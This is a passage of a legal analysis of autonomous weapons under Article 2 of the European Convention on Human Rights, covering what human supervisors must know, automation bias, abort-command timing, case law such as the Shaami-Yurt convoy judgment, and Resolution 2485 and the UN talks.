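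However well the police guard the paths, evacuation does not protect a gunman who surrenders before the munition strikes. If he throws down his rifle at 14:15 and the munition kills him two minutes later, only someone who could see him and stop the attack could have taken account of his surrender, unless the software could recognise it.

### What the State loses

Without the defence of honest belief, the State would have to show that the strike was actually necessary, which it could not do if the target was a child with a fishing rod. It might then ask the Court to look only at its precautions, as in the landmine cases. If the Court refused, it could find a violation even if the State had planned the mission carefully.

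The State could still use the weapon if it met the other requirements of Article 2. When the munition kills a gunman who is about to fire at an ambulance, for example, there is no mistake to excuse, so the State does not need the defence. The operator would not automatically be guilty of a crime, because a national court might acquit someone who sincerely believed at launch that only gunmen would die.

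A State that lost such a case could still find it difficult to carry on as before. It might have to pay compensation, and the Committee of Ministers, through which Council of Europe governments supervise compliance with judgments, could press it to change its rules. In 2021, officials advising the committee on earlier judgments against Romania noted that Romanian law still did not require the police to plan operations to avoid lethal force as far as possible. In the quarry case, the committee might ask for a data link, a shorter search or a guarded perimeter, and the government could probably choose among them.

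## What a human supervisor must know

A data link is of little use if the operator cannot tell what the images mean. An operator watching the quarry might see three figures on a path and not know that the local school has just closed for the day. The Court has never decided how much the supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to know, but it has examined an air strike in which nobody had told the controller that the road below the aircraft was full of refugees.

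### The convoy near Shaami-Yurt

In autumn 1999, while Russian forces were attacking Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, residents heard on national radio and television that a "humanitarian corridor" to neighbouring Ingushetia would open on 29 October. The European Court of Human Rights judgment *Isayeva v. Russia, Yusupova v. Russia and Bazayeva v. Russia* (2005) concerns three women who tried to use it. By early morning a queue had formed at a military roadblock on the border. Libkan Bazayeva estimated that it held more than 1,000 cars, trucks and buses. At about 11 a.m. a senior officer announced that the road would stay closed and ordered everyone back to Grozny. According to the head of the Chechen Red Cross, the officer also guaranteed that nobody would attack them on the way.

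At about 2 p.m., on the government's timing, two SU-25 aircraft began firing at the road near the village of Shaami-Yurt. They launched 12 unguided missiles, each of which scatters several thousand splinters over a radius of more than 300 metres. Medka Isayeva's two children had just climbed out of their minibus when a blast killed them. Ilona was 16, and Said-Magomed was a day short of his ninth birthday. Splinters wounded Isayeva and the second applicant, Zina Yusupova. The third applicant, Bazayeva, was unhurt but lost her family's vehicles and belongings. The government admitted 16 civilian deaths, and the Court thought the true number could be significantly higher.

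The mission order, dated the previous evening, was to stop heavy vehicles from taking fighters and supplies into Grozny. The air controller, whom the judgment calls "Sidorov", said nobody had told him about the corridor and he had heard nothing from the roadblock. Forward air controllers normally fly on missions close to Russian troops, but this one did not seem close enough, so they stayed in the control tower. When a pilot reported gunfire from a single truck, Sidorov gave permission to shoot. He could not see the road, but he knew from reconnaissance that fighters were in a nearby forest.

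The pilots said the road had been empty except for two trucks about 12 kilometres apart. The government argued that the convoy had driven into range after the missiles were in the air. The judges did not believe this. Explosions had hit several vehicles directly, and the attack had lasted at least an hour and a half. During that time the pilots had flown over the road repeatedly in good visibility, at times only 200 metres up, and "could not have failed to see the numerous cars".

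### What the Court decided

The European Court of Human Rights doubted that anyone had fired at the aircraft, but assumed for the sake of argument that the strike was a legitimate response to an attack. It still found unanimously that Russia had breached Article 2, because the authorities had not planned and carried out the operation "with the requisite care for the lives of the civilian population". The planners should have known about the refugees and used extreme caution. Neither the controller nor, apparently, the pilots had heard about the corridor, and nobody at the roadblock had warned them about the traffic. The controller "could not be involved in any independent evaluation of the targets". In the Court's view, all this put the people on the road at very high risk of being seen as suitable targets.

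Musco Eklund concludes that armed forces need a communication system that can alert pilots to the presence of civilians. The judgment gives more guidance than any other discussed so far on what information must reach people who use force. But the Court also based its finding on the extreme power of the missiles and the government's failure to cite any national law on the use of force in such situations. The pilots had a better view than anyone else and fired anyway, so a briefing might not have saved the convoy. The judges treated the missing information as one part of a careless operation and did not say whether it alone would have breached Article 2.

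A Russian military court had earlier come closer to describing a supervisor's task. It noted that the pilots were in "free chase" mode, meaning they decided whether to fire based on what they saw. They therefore had to assess both the targets and the possible harm to other people nearby, taking into account their weapons' precision and damage radius. A munition searching a road for targets operates in much the same way, but any such assessment must come from its software or from a person watching.

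### Four kinds of information

The convoy case suggests four things the supervisor of an autonomous weapon would need to know, though the judgment supports some more strongly than others.

| What the supervisor needs to know | What happened in the convoy case | Support in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Where civilians are | Nobody told the controller about the corridor or the refugees | Direct |
| What has changed since launch | The roadblock sent thousands of people back along the road and did not report it | Partial: this change came before the pilots fired |
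| What the weapon is about to attack, and why | The controller could not check the pilots' description of the target | By analogy, treating the software's output like a pilot's report |
| Which errors the weapon tends to make | The Court considered the missiles' power, not their error rate | By analogy, from the duty to plan for foreseeable dangers |

The government argued that the convoy appeared after the missile was launched. The judges rejected this on the facts, so they never said what would follow if it were true. Nobody could have used the information to change the path of an unguided missile anyway. But a munition that circles for half an hour leaves time for a report to arrive, and the criticism of the roadblock, where soldiers had about three hours to pass on what they knew, applies well to such a weapon.

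The word "why" in the third row comes from Article 36, a British campaign group whose name does not refer to the European Convention. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the group's 2013 report. The group wanted operators to know about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and why any specific object had come up as a target. Trabucco objects that the list adds nothing new, because the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to have such information. That may be a fair criticism of a proposal for new rules, but it also gives a State that wants to know what existing law requires a reason to take the list seriously.

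A supervisor needs to see the reason for a label because nobody can check the label without it. An operator who reads "armed man, 94 per cent" cannot tell whether the software has detected a rifle or a spade, but might be able to if the screen outlines the object. The convoy case is less helpful about the target, because it concerned bystanders. Outside armed conflict, Article 2 protects the target too, so the supervisor also has to see what the target is doing, including whether he is trying to surrender.

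Known errors include faults that developed that day as well as error rates from trials. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet, which its crew had identified as an incoming cruise missile, and narrowly missed a second jet. The ship's friend-or-foe system should have recognised both jets. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the system had broken down several times during the voyage, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. They therefore had no reason to give less weight to its readings or to the absence of a friendly identification.

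### Sharing the knowledge

One person does not have to know everything. The European Court of Human Rights did not object to dividing the work between pilots and controllers. The strike went wrong because the soldiers at the roadblock knew about the refugees but the controller, who could have refused permission to fire, did not. The judges also criticised Russia's investigation for failing to explain the "total absence of coordination" between the announcements of a safe exit and the military's plans. A State could probably spread the necessary knowledge along a chain of command, provided that somebody brings it together before the strike and has the authority to act on it.

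Some researchers think that a State must spread it. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study that the Stockholm peace research institute wrote with the ICRC, reports work by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke. They found that one operator cannot effectively monitor the weapon's critical functions, its surroundings and its technical condition all at once. They proposed a formula for the number of people needed:

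*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. A single munition with one payload would need three people, and five such munitions would need 11. Adding still more people makes coordination harder.

The Gettysburg incident shows the danger of spreading knowledge without making anyone responsible for acting on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the crew had taken for a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order.

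### The person who presses a button when a light comes on

Article 36 gave an example of control that is not meaningful, in which a person sits at a panel with a light and a button. When the software finds a target, the light comes on, the person presses the button, and the weapon fires. Officially, a human in the loop approves every attack, but an electrical switch could do the same job because the person knows nothing about the target or its surroundings.

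Musco Eklund compares the exchange between the Russian controller and the pilots to this example. The comparison is a little unfair to the controller, who heard a description of the truck, knew where it was and could have asked questions. But if the Court was dissatisfied with what he could do, it would hardly be satisfied with somebody whose only information is a light.

The soldiers in Gibraltar, whom the Court allowed to rely on their briefing, could also see the suspects and were free to hold fire. The person at the panel has no observations to compare with the light, so even if a State calls the light a kind of briefing, any belief that a strike is necessary is only a belief that the machine is reliable. The Court has not decided whether a human must assess each use of force, but this person would not help the State either way. If Article 2 requires such an assessment, nobody has made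 one. Otherwise, the State has to defend the strike by pointing to the weapon's accuracy and the State's planning, neither of which depends on the button.

Real operators have screens, so the harder case is someone who looks at a decent picture and approves nearly every attack. If the software is right 98 times out of 100, a perfect supervisor would approve 98 attacks, so a high approval rate does not prove that the operator is careless. Adequate supervision depends on whether the operator would notice the two mistakes.

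### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it in 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were aged 25 or under and had been to university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

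In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively, others that testing was still going on. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias using only AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture always contained enough information for a correct answer.

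The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, but these trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after statistical adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. These estimates are more relevant to a supervisor whose job is to catch errors. At the cadets' rate, a supervisor would accept about one in 12 wrong identifications despite having enough information to reject them.

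Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though Kahn and colleagues caution that some participants may have been confident in their first answer. As an example of too little trust, they cite the American warship USS Vincennes. In 1988 its combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. A State therefore cannot solve the problem just by telling supervisors to be suspicious.

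The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is encouraging that people use information about reliability, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's exaggerated claims might mislead the same cadets, which is a good reason to give supervisors accurate figures on known errors.

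The experiment probably makes supervision look easier than it is. Participants had to form their own view before they saw the advice, whereas an operator may see the software's label first. Nobody's life was at stake, and each person had only one aircraft to consider. The researchers also could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, a likely failure for someone watching a weapon that needs no approval to fire. However, the cadets were students, and experienced operators might do better. The public sample got only 52 per cent correct in practice, barely better than guessing, against the cadets' 77 per cent, so its results are weak evidence about a trained crew.

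People may also supervise a more reliable weapon less well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. SIPRI reports that people who think a system is reliable turn their attention elsewhere, especially if they have several systems to watch. If the software makes only two mistakes in 100 identifications, the supervisor will have seen dozens of correct ones before the first error.

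### A Patriot crew and a British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery mistook the jet for a hostile anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, but that several other factors had contributed (Caplin, 2004). One was a failure in the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the equipment had seemed to the airmen to be working normally.

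According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, the rules and the programming were also at fault. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too general and should have reflected the weapons that Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

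US Central Command found no negligence, because the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement in what they perceived as self-defence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). Both findings could be correct, because the people who fired, as in Gibraltar, may have acted as they were trained to, and the fault may lie in that training. A supervisor who has a working screen and the power to hold fire provides little protection if the State has trained that person not to doubt the machine.

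### Time and workload

A minute may not be enough time to assess a target for someone who has been watching an empty screen all night. SIPRI quotes a Patriot commander's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A person who has lost track of events needs time to work out what is happening before judging whether force is necessary. Shorter shifts would help, and so would giving the operator something to do, since people concentrate better when searching for an object than when monitoring a machine.

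An operator can run out of time even when each decision is simple. Suppose one operator supervises five munitions, each reporting a possible target every two minutes, so that a report arrives every 24 seconds on average. If the operator needs 30 seconds to study the picture and check for bystanders, they cannot assess every report, even if the reports arrive at regular intervals. The State could assign more operators, launch fewer munitions or narrow the search so that fewer reports arrive. Making the operator work faster would save time only by cutting out part of the assessment.

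The display also affects the decision. Trabucco notes in her article for the Modern War Institute that an operator may respond differently to "95 per cent enemy" than to a warning of a one-in-20 chance of killing civilians, although the probability is the same. A good interface would show the uncertainty plainly. It could also ask the operator what the object is before revealing the software's answer, as in the experiment with the cadets. This would take a few seconds but make it harder to agree with the software without looking.

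Trabucco objects more broadly that close human involvement gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. The objection is strong when a missile is approaching a ship, but much weaker when a munition is searching a village for people. In the cases discussed so far, the Court has given latitude to authorities facing a sudden emergency, but not to those trying to reduce staffing.

### What the Court has not specified

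The Court has set no standard for the quality of a supervisor's screen, the delay on a data link, the operator's workload or the number of weapons one person may watch. Musco Eklund finds only "basic guidelines" on situational awareness in its judgments. Kahn and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group's draft of May 2025 mentioned automation bias directly and called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. That wording does not specify how many munitions a State should assign to each operator.

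The Court is unlikely to set a fixed ratio of operators to munitions. It would more probably ask what the supervisor in each case could see, how long they had to look and what else they had to do. One operator for five munitions might be acceptable over empty sea but reckless over a market. Without a fixed standard, governments are free to design their own arrangements but cannot be sure in advance that they are lawful.

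Supervisors' over-trust in software is a well-known problem, so a State could hardly claim that a supervisor's failure to question it was unforeseeable. Under the principle in *Finogenov* that more predictable hazards require more protection, the State would have to plan for such failures. It could start by showing its own operators a mix of right and wrong identifications, at the pace of a real mission, and counting how many errors they catch. If they miss one error in five, the planners have to reduce the remaining risk in some other way, such as by searching a smaller area.

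## Whether a human must be able to stop an attack

An operator who catches a software mistake also needs a way to act before the weapon strikes. The Court has never ruled on whether Article 2 requires a State to provide one. Some lawyers want a person involved in every use of force, while some governments think careful decisions before launch can be enough.

### Approvals, vetoes and other commands

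Different forms of intervention, such as cancelling an attack, suspending it or deactivating the weapon, have different effects. A suspended munition can circle only until its battery runs down, and one that an operator deactivates in the air may fall with a live warhead. If a school bus appears on a road, the most useful command may be to remove the road from the search area and continue the rest of the mission.

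Engineers also have to decide what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. If it needs approval for each strike, a frozen screen or a sleepy operator prevents the attack, but if the operator has only a veto, the same failures let the attack go ahead. A weapon that waits for approval of every strike is not autonomous in the ICRC's sense, so a legal duty to obtain approval would rule out autonomous attacks, whereas a duty to provide a veto would allow them under supervision.

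### In sufficient time, at any point or at all times

Musco Eklund found that organisations and governments disagree about how long the power to intervene must last. The ICRC, the campaign group Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used relative terms such as "sufficient time". In 2019 the ICRC asked for a physical or communication link through which an operator could adjust the weapon's criteria and cancel the attack. The operator would need enough time to choose between options the system proposes, take back control or deactivate the weapon before it fires.

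Others used absolute terms. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group with German government funding, wanted the operator to be able to override the system "at any point in time", a power that the operator may never use. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents much of the developing world, wanted weapons to stay under direct human control and supervision "at all times". That standard is closer to remote control and leaves little room for autonomy.

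No weapon can literally meet either absolute standard. A diving munition eventually can no longer turn away, just as a police officer cannot call back a bullet. "Sufficient time" is more workable, but it does not specify what the time must be sufficient for. Under Article 2, the operator would need enough time to notice that force is no longer necessary and to prevent its use.

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive defined a human-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That is a sensible aim for an air defence battery that starts firing at the wrong aircraft, but it fits Article 2 badly, because a single unnecessary killing can breach the right to life even if the operators stop the weapon before it kills again.

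### Whether the command arrives in time

Simple arithmetic shows whether an abort command can work. Let *W* be the warning time, from the moment a reason to stop becomes visible until impact. The picture takes time *p* to reach the operator, who needs time *h* to understand it and decide. The command takes time *c* to reach the weapon, which then needs time *r* to turn away. The operator can prevent the strike only if:

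*W* > *p* + *h* + *c* + *r*

Suppose a child comes into view as a munition begins its final dive, ten seconds before impact. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

| | Fast link, attentive operator | Slow link, attentive operator | Fast link, operator watching another screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator (*p*) | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Operator understands and decides (*h*) | 4 s | 4 s | 9 s |
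| Command reaches the weapon (*c*) | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Weapon turns away (*r*) | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 7 s | 11 s | 12 s |
| Result | 3 s to spare | 1 s too late | 2 s too late |

All three operators have an abort button, and a government could describe each as "on the loop", but only one could save the child. To determine whether an operator could really stop an attack, a court would need figures like these, measured under the conditions of the mission.

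As an alternative to a faster link, engineers could make the munition circle for 20 seconds after it selects a target and send the operator a picture before it dives. This would give all three operators enough time if the child was visible while the munition circled. The delay does little harm if the suspect is walking along a path. But if the suspect is about to shoot somebody, the victim, whose life Article 2 also protects, may die during those 20 seconds.

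A ship's gun must fire at an incoming missile within seconds. The crew may have no practical chance to use a veto in that time, and the main human safeguard is their earlier decision to switch the gun on.

### A duty of constant personal engagement

Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (Geneva Academy, 2017), a study of autonomous weapons that guard borders and perimeters, gives the strictest reading of the right to life. Brehm argues that, as part of the duty to preserve human life, people who use such a weapon must remain "constantly and actively (personally) engaged in every individual application of force". Brehm concludes that this severely limits what police and border guards could lawfully do with autonomous weapons.

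Brehm argues that because everyone has a right to life, not only "innocent civilians", a State cannot justify a killing by showing that its weapon correctly placed someone in a category, such as people who cross a fence or escape from prison. Brehm cites the Cyprus cases in support. Kakoulli ignored warnings, according to the Turkish government, and may have carried a weapon. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v. Turkey* (2009), Turkish forces shot a Cypriot guard who had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm concludes that the authorities must assess the individual case even when a person disobeys, is suspected of carrying a weapon or wears an enemy uniform.

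Brehm adds that replacing guards with a machine removes one of the main reasons for shooting. A sentry who faces an armed intruder may have to fire in self-defence, but if the sentry is a gun on a tower, there may be nobody for the intruder to threaten. This argument applies even if the gun never makes a mistake, but it would not help an intruder who was about to attack people behind the fence.

The last step relies on the Court's remark in *Kakoulli* that border guards must be able to "assess all parameters". Brehm combines this with an argument by the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who object to fixing a targeting decision in advance because the world needs "constant adjustments". In their view, a system that has already factored the victim into a program does not show that person due respect, which requires considering what a specific act will do to them in the circumstances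 of the moment.

The cases support the demand for an individual assessment much better than the demand for constant engagement. The guards in Cyprus were at the scene, so the Court had no reason to say how long a distant operator must keep watching. An operator could ignore a munition while it crosses an empty field, then study the person it has found and decide whether it may strike. That operator would have assessed the individual without constant engagement. Brehm's reasoning shows why somebody should make a fresh assessment shortly before each strike, which is already a demanding rule.

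Brehm also considers a shot that nobody could stop. Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, imagined a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, too briefly for a human sniper to react. A machine that recognises the man's face could fire in time. Brehm accepts that this might be lawful if the machine works within very narrow limits of time and space, is under constant active supervision, and would certainly not hit a lookalike, such as a brother. The supervisor could switch the system off at any moment before the man appears, but could not veto the shot. Even on the strictest reading, then, the most important requirement is that somebody is following events closely when the weapon fires.

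### Control before launch

The United States took nearly the opposite view in its papers for the United Nations talks. As Musco Eklund reports, it argued that the law does not require a weapon to make legal assessments, and that people can make them before activating it, provided it is reliable enough to carry out their intentions. The 2012 directive also required that, after launch, a weapon complete its attacks within a time that matched the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions.

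Sweden reached a similar position from its experience with existing weapons. It thought people can exercise meaningful control before launch, even over a weapon that then selects its own target and cannot be called back. In 2014 Sweden had also said that humans should never be "out of the loop" in decisions to use force. The two statements are compatible only if the decision to launch counts as part of the loop, and most people don't use the phrase that way.

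These positions date from 2019 or earlier. The United States still favoured voluntary norms over binding rules at the Geneva conference in November 2026, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Both governments made the argument about control before launch in talks on humanitarian law. The United States is not bound by the European Convention, and Sweden was arguing about which weapons diplomats should regulate, not what the Court would accept.

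The argument is correct that a weapon need not understand the law and that people remain responsible for what they launch. But it is weak under Article 2 because a weapon's reliability does not keep the commander's information up to date. A munition may do exactly what the commander intended 20 minutes earlier, even though the commander would no longer want the attack after seeing who is on the road. The honest belief defence has the same problem.

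Musco Eklund takes a position between Brehm and these governments, arguing that Article 2 limits autonomy without ruling it out. In her view, people might meet the tests of necessity and proportionality through a combination of planning, context control, supervision and the ability to intervene. She does not say which combinations are enough, or whether any of them can omit the ability to intervene. But she writes that context control does not by itself make a use of force necessary and proportionate, so she seems to treat the four measures as a set to be used together rather than as options to choose from.

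### Control that varies with the weapon

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single rule for every weapon. They want human control to do three jobs: to catch the machine's failures, to keep somebody answerable for crimes, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. How much control this needs depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

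1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons. States could agree on exceptions, but a mere veto, level 4, would be allowed only for defensive weapons that attack objects. Level 3 would be allowed against people where no civilians are present, such as on the high seas or in a desert. A weapon's ability to loiter would favour tighter control. They would exclude level 5 unless the weapon's operating time and area are so limited that its targeting decisions can still reliably be traced to a person.

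The Korean Demilitarized Zone, the strip between North and South Korea, is a useful test of the exception for empty places. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can reportedly run fully autonomously there. Supporters of such guns say anyone who enters the zone must be a combatant, but the Geneva Academy study points out that North Korean defectors and at least one South Korean civilian have crossed it. A gun that fired at every human shape would kill the defectors. With level 3 control, an operator could refuse to approve the shot, so the exception is safer than the description of the place suggests.

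This approach suits the European Court of Human Rights, which considers all the circumstances rather than applying one rule to every weapon. It also explains why a veto may be enough for a ship's gun but not for a munition that searches for human targets. Its authority is less certain, because Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on just war theory, humanitarian law, criminal law and human dignity, not on Article 2. Their exceptions also depend on an international agreement that does not exist, so for now their strict default would apply everywhere.

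### A shell that nobody can recall

The standard objection to a strict duty is that it would rule out weapons such as the BONUS shell, whose submunitions nobody can stop after launch. Sweden relies on weapons of this kind to argue against requiring control "at all times". Many States have used them for decades without humanitarian complaints, so, on this argument, a duty that would rule them out is too broad.

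The lack of complaints about the shell is weaker evidence than it seems, because diplomats have tolerated it as a weapon of war against armoured vehicles and the Court has never examined it. Outside armed conflict, a police force could hardly justify firing an artillery shell at anyone, whatever its sensors could do. The objection is therefore a weak argument against a strict duty in peacetime. Brehm's version also avoids most of the objection in war, because the Geneva Academy study accepts "frequent, periodic" control over attacks during hostilities, and allows cruise missiles if people sufficiently limit the time and space in which the missiles operate by themselves. The objection is strongest against the absolute standards, which make no such allowance.

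A better explanation for tolerating the shell is that little can change before it strikes. Suppose that it flies for 60 seconds and its submunitions scan the ground for another ten, while a loitering munition searches for 30 minutes. Civilian vehicles enter the area at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour. The chance that at least one arrives during an attack lasting *T* hours is:

1 − e^(−*λT*)

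On a road with 12 vehicles an hour, the chance is about 21 per cent for the shell and over 99 per cent for the munition. On a track with one vehicle every five hours, the chance is about 0.4 per cent for the shell and 10 per cent for the munition. These hypothetical figures only partly support Sweden's intuition. The shell is riskier on the busy road than the munition is on the quiet track, so a short flight does not excuse careless planning. A munition that searches a larger area also usually crosses more roads, which raises *λ* as well as *T*.

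The submunitions attack only what matches their target profile, so a vehicle that arrives will not necessarily be attacked. An ordinary shell explodes wherever it lands. The shell that carries the submunitions may therefore be less dangerous to a passing car than the artillery it replaces, although a car next to a tank is in danger from either. Musco Eklund notes that people also decide the position of the target before they fire. If gunners aim at a group of tanks that scouts have just seen, the submunitions only choose among vehicles that a person has already decided to attack. This is quite different from sending a weapon to find out whether there are any tanks.

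Amoroso and Tamburrini make much the same distinction. They treat a salvo of missiles at a specific line of enemy tanks as an attack on targets that a person has chosen, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank twice. They are less willing to accept missiles that search a "kill box", an area in which the weapon may attack whatever fits its profile. On this approach, the shell would probably be acceptable if its crew fired it at known vehicles, but might not be if they fired it into a wood hoping to hit some there.

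A tank crew that climbs out to surrender during the last ten seconds may still die. Every artillery shell carries the same risk, and no reading of Article 2 can remove it without banning artillery. Musco Eklund finds it difficult to say what the Court would think of such weapons, and expects context control to influence the answer. The comparison with artillery shows that a State can sometimes do without a power to intervene, but not that it can do so when the weapon searches for half an hour.

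### When the data link fails

Jamming can turn a supervised munition into an unsupervised one mid-mission. Suppose police send a munition with a camera and an abort command to look for gunmen who are shooting at passers-by. The operator watches for five minutes before one of the gunmen switches on a jammer. The munition has 25 minutes of battery left and can keep searching by itself.

On Brehm's view, the munition would have to stop once jammed, because nobody can remain engaged in its use of force. A supporter of control before launch could let it continue if the commander had foreseen the jamming and still thought the search reliable. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule, the munition could not attack without a person's choice, whether or not it was jammed.

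The Court's principles favour stopping an attack when the link between operator and munition is lost, though they do not strictly require it. Jammers are common enough that a State could hardly call the loss of a link unforeseeable, and under *Finogenov* a predictable hazard creates a greater obligation to protect people. If the State relied on the operator's ability to abort to justify a long search, that justification no longer holds once the link is lost. The simplest plan is to program the munition to break off automatically when it loses contact.

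That plan lets anyone with a jammer defeat the weapon, which is partly why manufacturers advertise weapons, such as the HX-2, that can work without a continuous data connection. In the police example, the gunmen might keep killing people while the munition flies home. Article 2 does not allow the authorities to give up at that point, so they would need another way to protect the public, such as armoured vehicles or marksmen. An army under fire may have fewer alternatives.

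Some designs fall between stopping at once and searching alone for 25 minutes. The munition could finish an attack on a person the operator had already identified, if it had kept that person in sight and only a few seconds remained. Or the operator's permission could expire after two minutes unless renewed. On the quiet track, this would reduce the chance that a vehicle arrives unseen from about 8 per cent to 0.7 per cent. On the busy road, the chance would still be about 33 per cent, so the permission would have to expire much sooner or the police would have to close the road.

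### Resolution 2485 of the Parliamentary Assembly

On 27 January 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted Resolution 2485, a slightly amended version of the draft Cottier had presented. Under the resolution, people who use these weapons "must be capable of adjusting or nullifying" their effects "if necessary", which comes close to a duty to provide an abort command. The word "must" is stronger than anything the Court has said on the subject.

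But the sentence is in a paragraph on precautions under humanitarian law. The next paragraph, on the Convention, calls for clear national rules and standards no less strict than those for other weapons, and does not mention intervention. The word "nullifying" might require an abort command, though a State might argue that a timer set before launch is enough. The words "if necessary" could also exempt a shell whose flight is too short for circumstances to change.

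In a later, more cautious paragraph, the Assembly wrote that additional control while the weapon operates "may be thought necessary", and that human intervention "may be necessary" to comply with the law and to correct earlier shortcomings. The Assembly also called for human control at all stages of a weapon's life cycle, but those stages include design and activation, and it accepted that the degree of control could vary. A government that relies on control before launch could therefore agree with much of the resolution.

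The resolution binds neither governments nor the Court. It expresses the view of the Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments. When the Assembly wants an answer from governments, it adopts a recommendation to the Committee of Ministers, which then replies. The legal committee's report proposed only a resolution, so governments did not have to reply formally. The Court sometimes refers to the Assembly's texts when it interprets the Convention, and might cite this one as a sign of European opinion. But the resolution would be weak support for a strict duty, because the Assembly carefully hedged the paragraph on the operation stage.

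The Assembly was firmer about the need for new rules. The draft in Cottier's report had called a binding text the "long-term goal", and the final version dropped "long-term". The Assembly also invited States to consider starting work at the Council of Europe if the United Nations talks did not produce a consensus within a reasonable time.

### The United Nations talks

Nearly four years later, the talks have not produced a rule on intervention. The Geneva conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the States told their expert group to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, all parties to the European Convention, were in a group of seven States that had pressed for a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant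 step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

The mandate requires the experts to produce a text but does not settle how much human control that text must require. Their existing draft refers to human judgement and control, and Türkiye's reservation shows that it does not take this to mean constant direct control. Because the wording leaves room for that interpretation, Brehm could not rely on it. The United States could not rely on it either to show that control before launch is always enough. The draft is better evidence than Resolution 2485 of what governments will accept, because the Assembly's members do not speak for their governments.

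Even if the talks produce an instrument, it might not cover the cases in which Article 2 is strictest. Musco Eklund points out that the weapons convention under which the talks are held applies only to armed conflict and excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A rule on abort commands for armies would therefore not directly govern a police munition or a sentry gun on a peaceful border. The Court could still draw on it by analogy, and would have good reason to ask why the police should have less control over a weapon than soldiers do.

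Whether the instrument is binding may matter less at the European Court of Human Rights than in Geneva. In *Kakoulli* and *Nachova*, the Court used UN principles on firearms that were not a treaty, so it could do the same with voluntary norms on autonomous weapons. The wording would matter more. If the experts wrote that an operator must be able to stop an attack "where feasible", the judges would still have to decide whether a State that bought a munition without an abort command could have bought one that had it.

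## How armed conflict changes the requirement

When someone dies in a war, the Court must decide whether the Convention protected that person before it can ask whether anybody should have been able to stop the weapon. Article 1 obliges States to secure Convention rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", and the Court presumes that this includes people on a State's own territory. Jurisdiction was therefore not in question for the sentry gun and the police munition in the earlier examples. But armies often kill people in other countries, where jurisdiction is the exception, and the Court has been inconsistent about how widely that exception applies.

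### People killed abroad

The Court recognises two main forms of jurisdiction abroad. If a State's forces control an area, as Turkey's do in northern Cyprus, the State must secure the full range of Convention rights there. A State can also have jurisdiction over people who are under the authority and control of its agents, most obviously prisoners.

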